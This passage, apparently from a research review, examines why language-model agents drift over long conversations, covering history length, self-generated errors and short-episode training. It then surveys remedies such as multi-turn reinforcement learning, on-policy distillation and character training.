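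Arike and colleagues tested distance more directly. They replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. In nearly every case, agents drifted much less than after a real profit phase. In a second test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's actions with nonsense sentences, and drift rose with the number of nonsense sentences. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The researchers call the second result only suggestive because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. An agent that has learned to write nonsense may also fail for reasons unrelated to its goal.

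The clearest separation comes from Sinha and colleagues, who used the addition task with one number per turn. A model with a constant 99% chance of being right at each turn would have even odds of making no errors over $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.99$, or about 69, turns. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first test, fell below even odds within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to its existing total, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make the new answer wrong.

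Even when every earlier answer in the history was correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from length. But in models of every size, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Length and the model's own errors are therefore separate causes, and larger models have largely overcome only the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns of this simple task.

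Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by past errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue the pattern. The system also deletes their earlier reasoning from the history, so they may work out each turn afresh. Laban and colleagues found that two reasoning models got lost as badly as the others, but the two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model can do each addition without looking back at its earlier work, but it has to combine old messages when a user reveals a task in pieces. The reasoning models' longer replies also contained more assumptions, which the models could confuse with the user's requirements.

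The third explanation is that developers train models mostly on short episodes. Li and colleagues attribute drift to the mismatch between single-round training and open-ended conversations, but they did not test this. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one on short episodes and one on long ones, and compare how they behave in late turns. Finding that a model drifts less after training on conversations is weaker evidence, because such training could help even if its absence did not cause the drift.

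### Training on whole conversations and tasks

The simplest change is to give rewards throughout a conversation. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses PPO to train a model that plays a human user. Each action is a complete message, which a judge model scores from 0 to 1 for consistency. The trained model was significantly more consistent than one given only supervised fine-tuning, but this result is for whole dialogues and doesn't show how consistency changed from turn to turn.

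In one version of the reward, the judge checks each message against the original description of the character, and in another, against the character's other messages. If the character has already drifted, the second version could reward new messages for matching the drifted ones.

AdvancedIF, also in Kutomanov's summary, includes conversations with instructions that carry over many turns. Reinforcement learning that rewarded meeting every item on a checklist raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points. This score is also an average, so the gain could come entirely from early turns.

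On-policy distillation gives a signal at every token. The model in training, called the student, carries out a task itself, and a stronger teacher model then computes what it would have written at each point. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the standard loss, which in slightly simplified form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c_i)\big)\right]$$

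where $\tau$ is the student's run through the task, $N$ the number of tokens it wrote and $c_i$ everything before token $i$. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's runs would show the student only the situations that the teacher gets into. Here the student learns from situations that result from its own mistakes. This is important for agents because, as *TurnOPD* (2026) points out, an early action changes what the agent observes later.

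This loss weights every token equally, but late tokens do not necessarily provide an equally useful signal. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that the teacher assigns steadily lower probability to the student's text as a task goes on, and that longer training does not fix this. In the paper's method, the teacher takes some of the turns at first, and the student gradually takes over all of them. *ATOD* (2026), by contrast, found that a 1.7-billion-parameter student differed more from its teacher in early turns than in late ones.

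Both findings can be true. Suppose the student gives its chosen token a probability of 0.8 early in a task and the teacher gives it 0.4, while late in the task the figures are 0.2 and 0.15. The teacher gives the student's token a lower probability late in the task, but the difference between the two log-probabilities has shrunk from 0.69 to 0.29. A small late difference might mean that the student has learned well, or that both models are doing badly. The teacher also reads the student's whole history, and Menon and colleagues showed that strong models can start to drift when the history they are given contains drift. If this happens to the teacher, its training signal at late turns will reinforce the student's drift. Both measurements describe the training signal at each turn, not how well the finished student behaves late in a task.

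Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, avoid a misleading history by showing the teacher the full task in one message. The student, which is the same model, sees the task spread over several turns. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance in multi-turn conversations. This is strong evidence that the earlier drop in performance did not come from a lack of ability. The score measures success on tasks that a user reveals gradually, so it doesn't show whether a model would still follow a standing instruction after 50 turns.

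Character training aims to produce traits that persist without any instruction. *Open Character Training* (2025) does this with DPO and text in which the model reflects on its own character, and tests it on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. According to the paper, relying on model-based classifiers in some of these experiments may introduce bias and circularity. In *The Assistant Axis*, ordinary assistants moved furthest from their default in conversations with distressed users, so a demanding test of character training would be to compare the character before and after 15 turns of such a conversation.
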